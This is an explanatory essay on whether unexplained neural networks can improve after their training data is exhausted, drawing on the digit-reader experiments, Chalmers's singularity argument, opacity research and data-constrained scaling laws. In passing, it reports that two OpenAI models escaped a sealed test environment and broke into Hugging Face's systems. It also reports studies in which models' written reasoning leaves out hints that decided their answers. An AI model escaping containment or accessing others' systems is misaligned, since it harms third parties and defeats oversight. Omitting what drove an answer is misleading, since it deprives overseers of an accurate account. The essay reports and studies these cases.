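# Whether unexplained learned systems can still improve once their training data is exhausted

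## The argument and what it claims

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Most of the well-known AI systems of the 2020s, including the language models behind chatbots, are learned systems. Nearly all of these are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not the final numbers, and they generally cannot explain how those numbers produce a particular answer.

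These facts suggest an argument that learned systems can improve only up to a limit. If a network gets all its abilities from its data, it should stop improving once it has learned everything it can from that data. An engineer could still redesign it, as engineers redesign bridges, but that would require knowing how it works, and nobody knows how a large neural network works. It would follow that the network cannot improve any further. Whether this reasoning holds depends on some details of training and on what people mean by "improved".

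### How a neural network learns

One example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 16 by 16 grey dots, so the network receives 256 numbers. It multiplies these by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products, applies a simple curved function to each sum, and passes the results to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer has ten outputs, one for each digit, and the highest output is the network's answer. At the start the weights are random, so the answers are useless.

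For each training image, the training program compares the ten outputs with the correct label and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answer. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

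new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

Training usually takes many passes over the data, each using every example once. No one ever tells the network what a loop or a stroke is.

Engineers track two error rates. Training error is the share of training examples that the network still gets wrong. The second, which is the one that matters, is the error on examples the engineers kept out of training. A network with enough weights can reach zero training error by fitting the accidents of its particular examples, much as a student can memorise last year's exam, and still do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting.

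In his 2022 essay *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described rebuilding one of the oldest practical examples, a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read postal-code digits. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. The network had about 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images. After 23 passes through the training images, it misread 45 of them, or 0.6%, and 82 of 2,007 unseen ones, or about 4%.

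All those weights would fit on a couple of dozen printed sheets, but reading them would explain very little. No weight stands for a rule such as "an 8 has two loops". Most of the weights affect the answers for many different digits, and what any of them does depends on the others. Language models have billions of weights or more. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's engineers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that come out, and that the result is "a dense web of connections" that people struggle to understand. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, adds that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new abilities. Failing to predict differs from failing to explain, and there are several kinds of opacity, but the argument needs only the loose sense,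 in which the system works and experts cannot say how its internal numbers produce its outputs.

### Four premises and a conclusion

- **P1.** The system's competence comes only from its training data.
- **P2.** Once the data is exhausted, further training adds nothing.
- **P3.** The only other way to improve the system is to redesign it, which requires an explanation of how it works.
- **P4.** Nobody has that explanation.
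- **Conclusion.** Once its training data is exhausted, the system cannot improve.

Here, data is exhausted when a given training method gains nothing more from it. P2 is then nearly true by definition for that method, but it remains an open question for every other method.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Let I stand for "the system improves", T for "further training improves it", R for "redesign improves it" and E for "someone has an explanation of how it works". For a system whose data is exhausted, P2 gives not-T. P3 gives two conditionals, "if I, then T or R" and "if R, then E". P4 gives not-E, which implies not-R by the second conditional. Since T and R are both false, the first conditional gives not-I.

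That derivation does not use P1, which is a reason to believe P2. If competence could also come from the layout of the network or the rules of a game, a system that had run out of data might still have more to learn. Refuting P1 therefore weakens the case for P2 but does not by itself refute the conclusion.

P3 contains two claims, that no third route exists and that redesign requires an explanation, and the argument fails if either is false. P4 is in the present tense, so it can support at most the conclusion that the system cannot improve for now, since research might supply the explanation later.

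A more serious difficulty is that "redesign" is ambiguous. It could mean editing the finished weights by hand, which plausibly does require an explanation nobody has. But then P3 looks false, because an engineer can change the training method and train a new network instead. "Redesign" could also mean changing the training method. That presumably requires an explanation of the method, which the engineers wrote themselves. They only partly understand why one method works better than another, so this does not settle the matter. Still, P3 and P4 are each most plausible on a different meaning of "redesign", and a defender has to find one meaning on which both are true.

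### Who holds which part

This version of the argument is pieced together from different sources. Several AI sceptics have defended something close to one or another of its premises, usually to support a different conclusion.

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and author of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a claim close to P3. In a 2023 interview with Moritz, *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*, he said that a machine cannot plan a better machine unless it already contains the blueprint for it ("You either have the blueprint or you don't"). Larson credits the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and dates it to 1950. He supports it by arguing that a person who could describe the wheel a year before its invention would already have invented it. By the same reasoning, a machine that knew what a more intelligent machine would be like would already have that intelligence. He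 also holds that machine learning works only from past data and performs badly on anything truly new, a claim related to P1.

Larson himself says that von Neumann made an exception for improvement that is "purely random". Training is neither purely random nor planned from a blueprint. The digit reader's 9,760 weights started as random numbers, and the training procedure adjusted them by following the slope of the loss downhill. Nobody had a blueprint for the weights, and the designers needed only a way to tell a better set from a worse one. Von Neumann is also an awkward authority for the claim, because he wrote elsewhere that automata above a certain critical size could produce others more complex than themselves. Larson also does not hold the conclusion above. He allowed that one could extrapolate from the language model GPT-4 to a GPT-4.5. He thought nobody could extrapolate to general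 intelligence, but even there he added "never say never".

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), make the much stronger claim that artificial intelligence at the general human level is impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that the only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of the system being emulated. They also argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and that the brain is one. They then infer that a runaway sequence of self-improving machines is impossible too, because it would have to include a machine of the kind they have ruled out.

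Like P3 and P4, Landgrebe and Smith's argument says that building requires understanding and that the understanding is missing. But they think it is missing for good, on mathematical grounds, and they mean understanding of the brain, not of the finished network. Their step from "general intelligence" to "emulation of the human system" also fits learned systems least well, since the digit reader works although nobody supplied a mathematical model of how people read digits. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that reading digits is a narrow task, and they readily grant successes on narrow tasks. In discussing AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, they even allow that two algorithms playing against each other can generate strategies absent from the examples the engineers supplied. This concession counts against P1, at least for games with fixed rules.

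Two of their claims about the inside of a neural network relate more closely to P1 and P2. They describe a network as a mathematical model that results from constraining an optimisation procedure with training data and settings. They also say that even "self-learning" models behave deterministically once engineers have trained and deployed them.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make the same point in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a newspaper-style piece from July. They were replying to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which machines that surpass people begin to improve themselves faster than anyone can follow. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer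 and Peter replied that a model's weights are fixed by the time anyone uses it, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the episode. Making a model smarter, they wrote, takes another training run with new data curated by people, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

Riemer and Peter are right about fixed weights. Their further claim, that a smarter model needs new human-curated data, is much bolder. It is hard to reconcile with their concession a few lines later that models already help to generate training data, tune prompts and write the software around them. They answer that people still start every such round of training or engineering. That may be true, but who starts a round doesn't affect whether it produces a better model.

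### Three meanings of "improve"

Part of the trouble in that exchange is that "the model gets better" can mean at least three things. A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, might itself improve. Engineers might improve the training method and use it to produce a better model. Or the system might improve through new experience. Karpathy's digit reader is small enough to try all three on.

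If someone freezes the network after its 23 passes, it will misread the same 82 of the 2,007 unseen images every time it is tested on them. On this interpretation the conclusion is true, but it hardly needs the four premises, because a frozen model by definition does not change. Riemer and Peter mean this when they say that a model cannot make itself smarter.

Karpathy kept the same 7,291 images and changed the method. He had checked that adding more passes to the original set-up gave no substantial gain, so the data was more or less exhausted for that method, as in P2. He first replaced the formula for the loss. Training errors fell to zero, but errors on unseen images rose slightly, from 82 to 87. A newer rule for adjusting the weights brought errors on unseen images down to 72, and shifting each training image by up to a pixel in any direction reduced them to 43. Finally, he added dropout,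 which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and a simpler curve inside the network, and trained for 80 passes. The new network misread 32 unseen images, about 60% fewer than the original 82.

The shifted copies came from the old images plus the knowledge that a 7 moved one pixel to the left is still a 7. A defender of the argument could fairly object that they are new data, and the 72 errors before any shifting are close enough to 82 that luck can't be ruled out. But P3 requires an explanation of how the network works, and Karpathy did not use one. He never asked what any of the weights did. He saw from the gap between training error and error on unseen images that the network was overfitting, and tried remedies that other researchers had found by trial and error over 33 years. On this reading, the conclusion fails for the digit reader, unless a network with new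 weights counts as a new system and not an improved one. That use of "system" is defensible, but it would also mean that a car maker's new model never counts as an improved car.

The final change is to add experience while keeping the original method. With 50,000 training images instead of 7,291, and 100 passes, the old network made 54 errors. With the modern method as well, it made 24. Neither result counts against P2, which is only about exhausted data, but the extra images show that the conclusion does not apply while new experience keeps arriving. For handwritten digits, that supply depended on people to write and label the examples. A program that plays games, or writes code and runs it, produces new experience by acting. If that experience counts as training data, the data need not run out while the program keeps acting. Otherwise P1 is false, because some of the program's competence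 comes from something other than training data.

### Extendible methods

The method reading appeared in philosophy before the current language models existed. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) examined the idea that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones. He used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ is the relevant one here, and it rests on what Chalmers called an extendible method: "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". He argued that if people produce AI at all, they will do it by an extendible method, that they will soon afterwards be able to extend the method, and that the extended method will yield AI+.

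Given the definition, the later steps follow immediately, as Chalmers pointed out. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the method will be extendible, and some methods are not. The standard way of producing human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, and improving that process does not produce exceptionally intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change that. Copying a brain in software has the same limitation, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. But Chalmers thought that if machine learning produced AI, people could probably soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process.

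Comparing training with reproduction helps in judging P3 and P4. Engineers cannot explain how a trained network works, just as parents cannot explain how a child's brain works. If Chalmers is right, training is extendible and reproduction is not, so the lack of an explanation cannot account for the difference. The difference more likely depends on whether people can vary the method and measure the results. Engineers can do both in an afternoon with a network that reads digits, while parents can vary very little and would have to wait decades to measure the results.

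Chalmers named two ways to extend machine learning, which were to learn for longer or to improve the algorithm. The argument from exhausted data addresses longer learning with P2, which holds that more training on exhausted data gains nothing, so only new experience would help. It needs P3 to rule out improving the algorithm. In 2010, Chalmers gave little support for that second possibility. He called it "likely" but offered no separate argument for learning algorithms, only the general observation that technological advances soon make any computational product obsolete. He also acknowledged that human intelligence might happen to lie at a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can create.

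One of Chalmers's critics, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, came closer to P3 than Larson does. He held that designing a system of greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that machine learning and artificial evolution may take a quite different route from human intelligence, so self-knowledge is not required. This answers Aleksander's demand for an explanation of people, but it does not quite answer P3, which requires an explanation of the machine.

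The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (McDermott, 2012) that no method is extendible without limit. A companion report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott, 2012), states that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists expect the two to differ. But the formal version requires far more of a method than that it be "easily improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Each round of improvement has to yield a program that quickly solves every problem, up to some larger size, from one of the hardest families in NP.

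McDermott's simpler point was that endless improvements can still add up to a limited total. If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r), where g is the first gain. For example, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied that his argument for AI++ defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, δ, so n generations add at least nδ and the total has no ceiling. This is correct, but whether such generations will keep coming depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He does not claim to have proved it, and Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, has since argued that Chalmers's defence of it rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

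None of that affects the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers wrote that "small finite extendibility is enough" for that step, so a method that people can improve only a few times will still do. Similarly, P1 to P4 are meant to show that a system whose data is exhausted cannot improve at all, and a single improvement from a better method on the same data is enough to refute that conclusion. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that gains from better methods on fixed data shrink and eventually level off. Neither McDermott's arithmetic nor the digit reader counts against that claim. After reaching 32 errors, Karpathy tried several more modern techniques, gained very little from them, and judged that any further improvement would probably take a larger network.

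## What it means for a system to be unexplained

P4 is the claim that nobody has explained how the system works. Whether it is true depends on what the explanation has to cover. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. Similarly, a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

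A network can have either kind of opacity without the other. Suppose training gives one network a certain set of weights, and a random-number generator happens to give an untrained network the same ones. The two networks are equally hard to read, but the second has no training history to explain. A network with only two weights is easy to read, but if thousands of examples nudged those weights in a random order that nobody recorded, no expert can say how they got their final values.

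Søgaard traces each kind of opacity to one cause. His test is to take a model that people can follow, such as a short set of nested if-then rules, add one property of neural networks, and see whether people can still follow it. Size alone makes the rules unreadable, since nobody can keep track of a million of them. Training on small batches alone hides where the weights came from, because the order of the examples affects the result. Landgrebe and Smith had argued instead that networks are opaque because they do not work in the ways people assign meaning to the world. Søgaard replies that an inner unit of a network is a compound of its inputs, much as mass is volume times density, and that people can cope with compounds until there are too many. If he is right, P4 is a claim about scale, and any explanation short enough to read has to leave something out. Engineers can sometimes prune 19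 of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000.

Karpathy's digit reader is opaque in both ways, yet Karpathy knew its training method completely because he had programmed it. Anyone with the same images and starting numbers could repeat the run, write down all of the roughly 1.6 billion changes to individual weights, and arrive at the same network. Even that record would explain almost nothing. So P4 is true of the finished weights and their history, but false of the steps of the method.

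### Knowledge that a network cannot use

Søgaard's definitions are about what outside experts can say. A network can also be opaque to itself, in that it can use what it has learned only by running the task it was trained on. The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith made this point in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). A network's weights mix all aspects of its knowledge together, so nothing can work on one aspect separately. They describe the result as "knowledge in the system" that is "not yet knowledge to the system", a phrase Dennett quotes in *Learning and Labeling* (1993). Budding proposes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that what language models know about meaning is tacit in a similar way.

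Karmiloff-Smith got the idea from children who went beyond tasks they had already mastered. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (Abrahamsen, 1993) retells her example of drawing. At three or four, a child can draw a person only by running through the whole routine. When an experimenter asks for a man who does not exist, a child of about five may leave out a leg, and an older one may swap an arm with a leg. Karmiloff-Smith proposed that the child recodes the routine into parts it can rearrange, a process she called representational redescription. According to *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021), she held that this process is triggered by success rather than failure, so the child starts reworking what it knows even though it has no mistakes left to correct. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the endpoint of learning for a network is "the starting point" for a child.

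Training on exhausted data stops at the same point: once the digit reader fits its images as well as it can, its weights no longer change. A system that could rework what it had learned might improve without new data and without an engineer who understood it. If P3 is true, this third route does not exist. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's diagnosis therefore supports P3 for the networks of their day, but it also describes an ability that would refute P3.

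They also suggested that a network might get that ability if one kept the trained network and pruned a copy of it, removing the least relevant units until the copy was small enough to use elsewhere. Abrahamsen thought this the most original idea in their paper, but she had tried to work out a similar scheme for copying networks and could not think of any pair of tasks where it had an obvious advantage. (Adapting a copy of a trained network to a new task has since become routine.) She also doubted that children recode anything. She suggested that they may instead acquire general skills for using concepts they already have, so that a child who knows what a leg is can find the leg in its drawing routine and leave it out. She thought it would be hard to decide between the two accounts from the evidence.

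Dennett proposed in his commentary that what networks lack is language. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the evolutionary rationale is obvious to biologists but means nothing to the cuckoo. People can grasp such a rationale, Dennett thought, because they have words, which they can store, compare and combine away from the situation that prompted them. On his account, a child starts with labels it does not understand. Its mother warns it about the hot stove, and it repeats the sounds whenever it goes near. The labels gradually acquire meaning, until the child can think about heat in general. A polar bear deals with snow skilfully but cannot consider snow "in general", because it cannot extract the concept from the network that contains it. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had argued the reverse, that language is one product of a deeper capacity for redescription. Dennett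 presented his view as a set of testable hunches and granted that the truth was probably more complicated.

Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built networks that operate on part of their own knowledge. A list of numbers represents each task, such as winning at poker. One network uses that list to adjust the weights of another, which plays the game, so changing the list changes how it plays. Since neural networks are good at turning one list of numbers into another, the same system can learn to convert the list for winning at a game into the list for losing at it.

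Lampinen and McClelland made 40 tasks from five simple card games, each in eight versions. They trained a network on 36 of them and held out the four in which the player has to lose at poker. The network learned how to switch from winning to losing on the other games, then applied this to poker. On its first attempts at losing, it earned 85% of what perfect play would have earned, compared with 64% for human volunteers. However, the volunteers had also earned only 64% when playing to win, so their score didn't drop when they switched to losing, while the network's dropped from nearly perfect. The network had also practised losing at four other games, whereas the volunteers had learned only one game.

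An experiment with a small grid game bears on Dennett's proposal. The player had to collect objects of one colour and avoid another, and the new task reversed red and blue. Converting the list representing the old task earned 88% of the best possible reward when the system had learned the conversion from examples, and 69% when it worked from a verbal cue. A system that had only a verbal description of the new task scored about −93%, because it kept collecting the wrong colour. Words therefore helped the system change an existing representation, but did not produce the new behaviour on their own. In a test with coloured shapes, words alone worked about as well as conversion, probably because the training tasks included close relatives of each new one. These networks knew only a few words, so we can infer little from either result about a model trained on a large share of all human writing.

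The poker player could switch without anyone explaining its weights. But Karmiloff-Smith had described something learners do for themselves, and McClelland admitted in 2021 that this was still missing. He wrote that Lampinen was carrying out the "active and constructive process". Lampinen decided that winning and losing were worth relating and assembled the examples.

### Models that write out their reasoning

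Language models now routinely write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model works on symbols it has produced, much as Dennett's child does. To meet Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's demand, the text would have to affect the answer and express the knowledge that the network actually uses. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when information passes from the question through the written steps to the answer. If some of it goes straight from question to answer, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the steps can look sensible even if the model did not rely on them.

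Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the reasoning steps a model writes out affect its answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step (by changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school arithmetic problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases, and in 94.5% it continued as if the error were not there. On harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 40.9% of cases. The 94.5% figure is less reliable because it depends on another language model's classification of whether the error was ignored or corrected, and those classifications changed greatly with the wording of the instructions. The rates of following the error did not depend on that wording. The written steps seem to matter most where the model cannot easily do without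 them, but Jia and Mu make no claim about whether the steps reflect the computation that produced them.

It is also hard to tell from the text of a model's reasoning which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model suspected a mistake at two steps that read almost alike. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. When language models judged such steps by their text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but scored far below the limit set by the precision of the measurements.

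Du and colleagues found that a small model with its reasoning mode on was already likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, against 24% with the mode off. These figures do not show, as Du and colleagues infer, that the model had effectively solved the problems before it began to write. Each restarted run also wrote out its reasoning, so a model that reliably reasons its way to the answer would produce the same figures.

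Omissions are a better-known problem. When researchers plant a hint about the answer in a question, models use the hint but mention it in only a minority of their reasoning texts, according to the review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites later work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that models may omit the hint because the length of their text is limited, which would make the record incomplete but not false. This is a fair defence of the models' honesty, but a text that leaves out what decided the answer still does not make that knowledge available. Some researchers therefore compare the text directly with the model's internal states, as in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), although a match with a few selected signals may cover only part of the computation.

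In other experiments, researchers ask models about themselves. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models in the study though no longer among the strongest available, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They did so before the injection had affected any text from which they could have inferred it. That comes close to knowledge "to the system", but Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and noticing a planted concept is far less than explaining how one reaches an answer. He also points out that models can misdescribe how they calculate.

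Models can sometimes report habits that nobody described to them. Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it could then state that its code is insecure, as summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues found that such self-knowledge is easy to induce but separate for each domain. This does not necessarily distinguish models from children, since Karmiloff-Smith thought that redescription also happens one domain at a time. However, a correct self-report may not require any access to internal states, according to a sceptical review in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026).

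One test is whether a model's descriptions of itself contain information that another model couldn't work out from its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

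*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) perhaps comes closest to showing a network redescribing itself. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features, which are recurring patterns in its internal activity. With under 1% of the training examples, it reached 71% to 89% of its final score on four measures. A different model trained to describe the same features reached 24% to 66% of its own final score, which was also lower. So a network has some advantage in describing itself. But the researchers chose the features and supplied the descriptions to learn from, as Lampinen had chosen the card games. Written reasoning is also limited as a substitute for what the child does, because it leaves the weights unchanged unless someone trains the model on the text.

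### Whether improvement requires understanding

If neither a network nor its engineers can explain the network, P3 implies that they cannot redesign it. Aleksander's demand for complete self-knowledge is an extreme version of this view, and would disqualify human designers as well as today's models. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. The eyebrows may now sway her diagnoses, and she may be unable to tell whether they do, since people's reports about their own minds are often unreliable.

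Chalmers gave Aleksander another counterexample besides machine learning and artificial evolution. Engineers might copy a brain in software by brute force, with little theory, and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy. This would show that people can build an intelligent system they do not understand, but P3 is about improving one, and Chalmers himself thought that a more faithful copy of a brain would be no more intelligent. Natural evolution is a better example, because it improved brains for hundreds of millions of years without anyone understanding them.

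In the eighteenth century the English breeder Robert Bakewell deliberately used selection to produce sheep that fattened faster than their ancestors, mainly by mating the best animals with each other. Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with the achievements of breeders and admitted that the laws of inheritance were unknown. Biologists took up Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity only in 1900. So for more than a century breeders improved animals without knowing how inheritance works, let alone how it produces wool or fat. They needed animals that differed, a way to tell which were better, and the patience to breed from those. But selection within a closed flock gradually uses up the differences it depends on, and progress slows until the breeder brings in new stock. A defender of the argument could reasonably expect progress from a fixed set of training data to slow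 in a similar way.

The psychologist Gary Marcus gave P3 more practical support in *Deep Learning* (2018), where he complained that neural networks are difficult to engineer with. In conventional code, programmers give each variable a readable name, but developers can identify a part of a network only by its position. Peter Norvig of Google had observed that machine learning lacks the transparency of classical programming, along with the ability to build a system piece by piece and trace its faults. Marcus also cited the researcher Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft engines, which engineers assemble from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee. Machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. It is fairly easy to make a network work in limited circumstances, but much harder to ensure that it will work on new data or inside a larger system.

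These are serious difficulties, but they concern reliability and repair. Karpathy's changes reduced the errors on 2,007 unseen digits, though that does not guarantee fewer errors on digits from another country. P3 requires the stronger claim that he could not have reduced the errors on the unseen digits at all. Marcus did not make that claim, and he wrote that opacity might not matter if a system were robust and self-contained enough. He did suspect that deep learning was approaching a wall. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2018 while remaining opaque, but engineers also gave them far more data, so that record does not settle how much they can improve with data held fixed.

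The same disagreement had become public a few weeks before Marcus's paper appeared. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said while accepting an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked in many ways and had contributed to metallurgy and glassmaking, but said its theories were wrong. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It made training faster, and researchers repeated a standard explanation of why, but Rahimi saw no good evidence for that explanation. He accepted this for photo-sharing but wanted much more rigour for systems that affect health care or public debate.

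Yann LeCun, who had built the original digit reader and was by then at Facebook, replied that engineering had often come before theory. People made telescopes before they had a full theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that it was dangerous to neglect a method because theory had not caught up, since that was why researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade.

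Rahimi and LeCun agreed on the point that matters for P3, that people can improve a system before they can explain it. Rahimi's example, batch normalisation, had improved training without an established explanation. LeCun's example was the steam engine. James Watt greatly reduced its fuel consumption in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of how efficient such an engine could be until 1824. Watt had measured how much steam the older engine wasted and had a good idea of where the heat went, but knowing one fault and how to measure it is much less than the explanation P3 requires.

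## When training data counts as exhausted

According to P2, further training adds nothing once the data is exhausted. People who worry about AI running out of data use "exhausted" in at least three senses:

- The model has trained on every example once.
- Further passes over the data no longer reduce the model's error on unseen examples.
- Nobody can obtain any more data produced by people.

More passes over the training data had stopped improving Karpathy's digit reader, although people could still have collected more handwritten digits. Conversely, a company could have a copy of everything people have ever written and have trained on it only once.

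### Overfitting

Extra passes over the same data eventually stop helping because of overfitting. Suppose a language model trains on a million web pages by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Thousands of the pages show that a time of day tends to follow "closes at", but only one gives a particular bakery's closing time. In the first passes, the general pattern has far more influence because thousands of pages push the weights in the same direction. Once the model has learned that pattern, much of the remaining loss comes from details like the bakery's hours, and the easiest way to reduce it is to memorise them. Memorising them doesn't help the model predict other pages, and it can disturb weights that the general patterns depend on.

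During a training run, the loss on unseen text tends to fall, flatten out and then rise, while the loss on the training text keeps falling. The data is exhausted for that run when the loss on unseen text is at its lowest. Engineers often keep the weights from that point and discard the later ones, which they call early stopping.

The point where the curve bottoms out depends on the network and the settings as well as the data. A larger network has more room to memorise, so its curve usually turns upwards sooner. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, delays the turn because a weight that helps with only one page tends to shrink towards zero. So nobody can tell from a dataset alone whether it is exhausted.

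The lowest loss on the curve may still be a fairly stable measure. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which is about models that find relevant documents, reports that this minimum varies much less with the settings than the curve as a whole does.

### What repeated text is worth

Until about 2023, developers trained most large language models on each text only once, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of reusing data by training more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion weights, for up to 1,500 passes. In one comparison of two models with 8.7 billion weights, one made a single pass over 178 billion tokens and the other made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss on unseen text was only 0.5% higher.

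A model can still have a great deal to learn from its data after seeing it once. In one experiment with just 100 million tokens, the best results came from using about 20 to 60 times as many weights and passes as the standard recipe for a single pass. This more than halved the loss, though it took about 7,000 times as much computation.

Muennighoff and colleagues summarised the value of repeats in a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in a single pass:

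effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15, fitted to the paper's results. For four passes, R is 3, so the bracket is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18, and the effective data is about 3.7 U. The table gives other cases and compares the value of the last pass with that of the same amount of fresh text.

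| Passes | Effective data | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 U | 8% |
| No limit | 16 U | 0% |

If the formula is right, a model trained on repeated text can never do better than it would after one pass over 16 times as much fresh text. This seems to give P2 only limited support, because the value of another pass approaches zero slowly and R* was measured for one training method.

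### Too many passes

The loss predicted by the formula levels off but never rises, so the formula leaves out overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this. They saw some of their models get worse partway through training, including ones that made 44 passes over the data, and expected better settings to prevent it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same rise in loss after too many repeats, for both general web text and specialised text.

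Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a separate cost for overfitting. In the simplest version of their formula,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of weights, and the other letters apart from U and R are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The next two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text. In the text term, repeated tokens count as much as fresh ones. The last term is the loss added by overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text.

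The loss is lowest when one more pass would raise the last term by as much as it lowers the text term. Setting the two slopes equal gives

best number of passes = (β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N))^(1/(1+β))

The best number of passes rises with the amount of unique text and falls with the size of the network. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual setting cut P by about 70%. If β is about 0.3, a typical value, and the other constants stay the same, the best number of passes for the same text and network size rises to about two and a half times its previous value, so the data takes much longer to exhaust.

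They also trained the models that each formula recommends. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the 2023 formula recommended 950 million weights and seven passes, while theirs recommended 2.2 billion weights and three passes. Their model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the 2023 formula's model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) A third formula, which treats repeated text as new, recommended ten passes, and the resulting model reached 20.4. This was worse than the 19.0 reached by the model the same formula recommended for half the computation.

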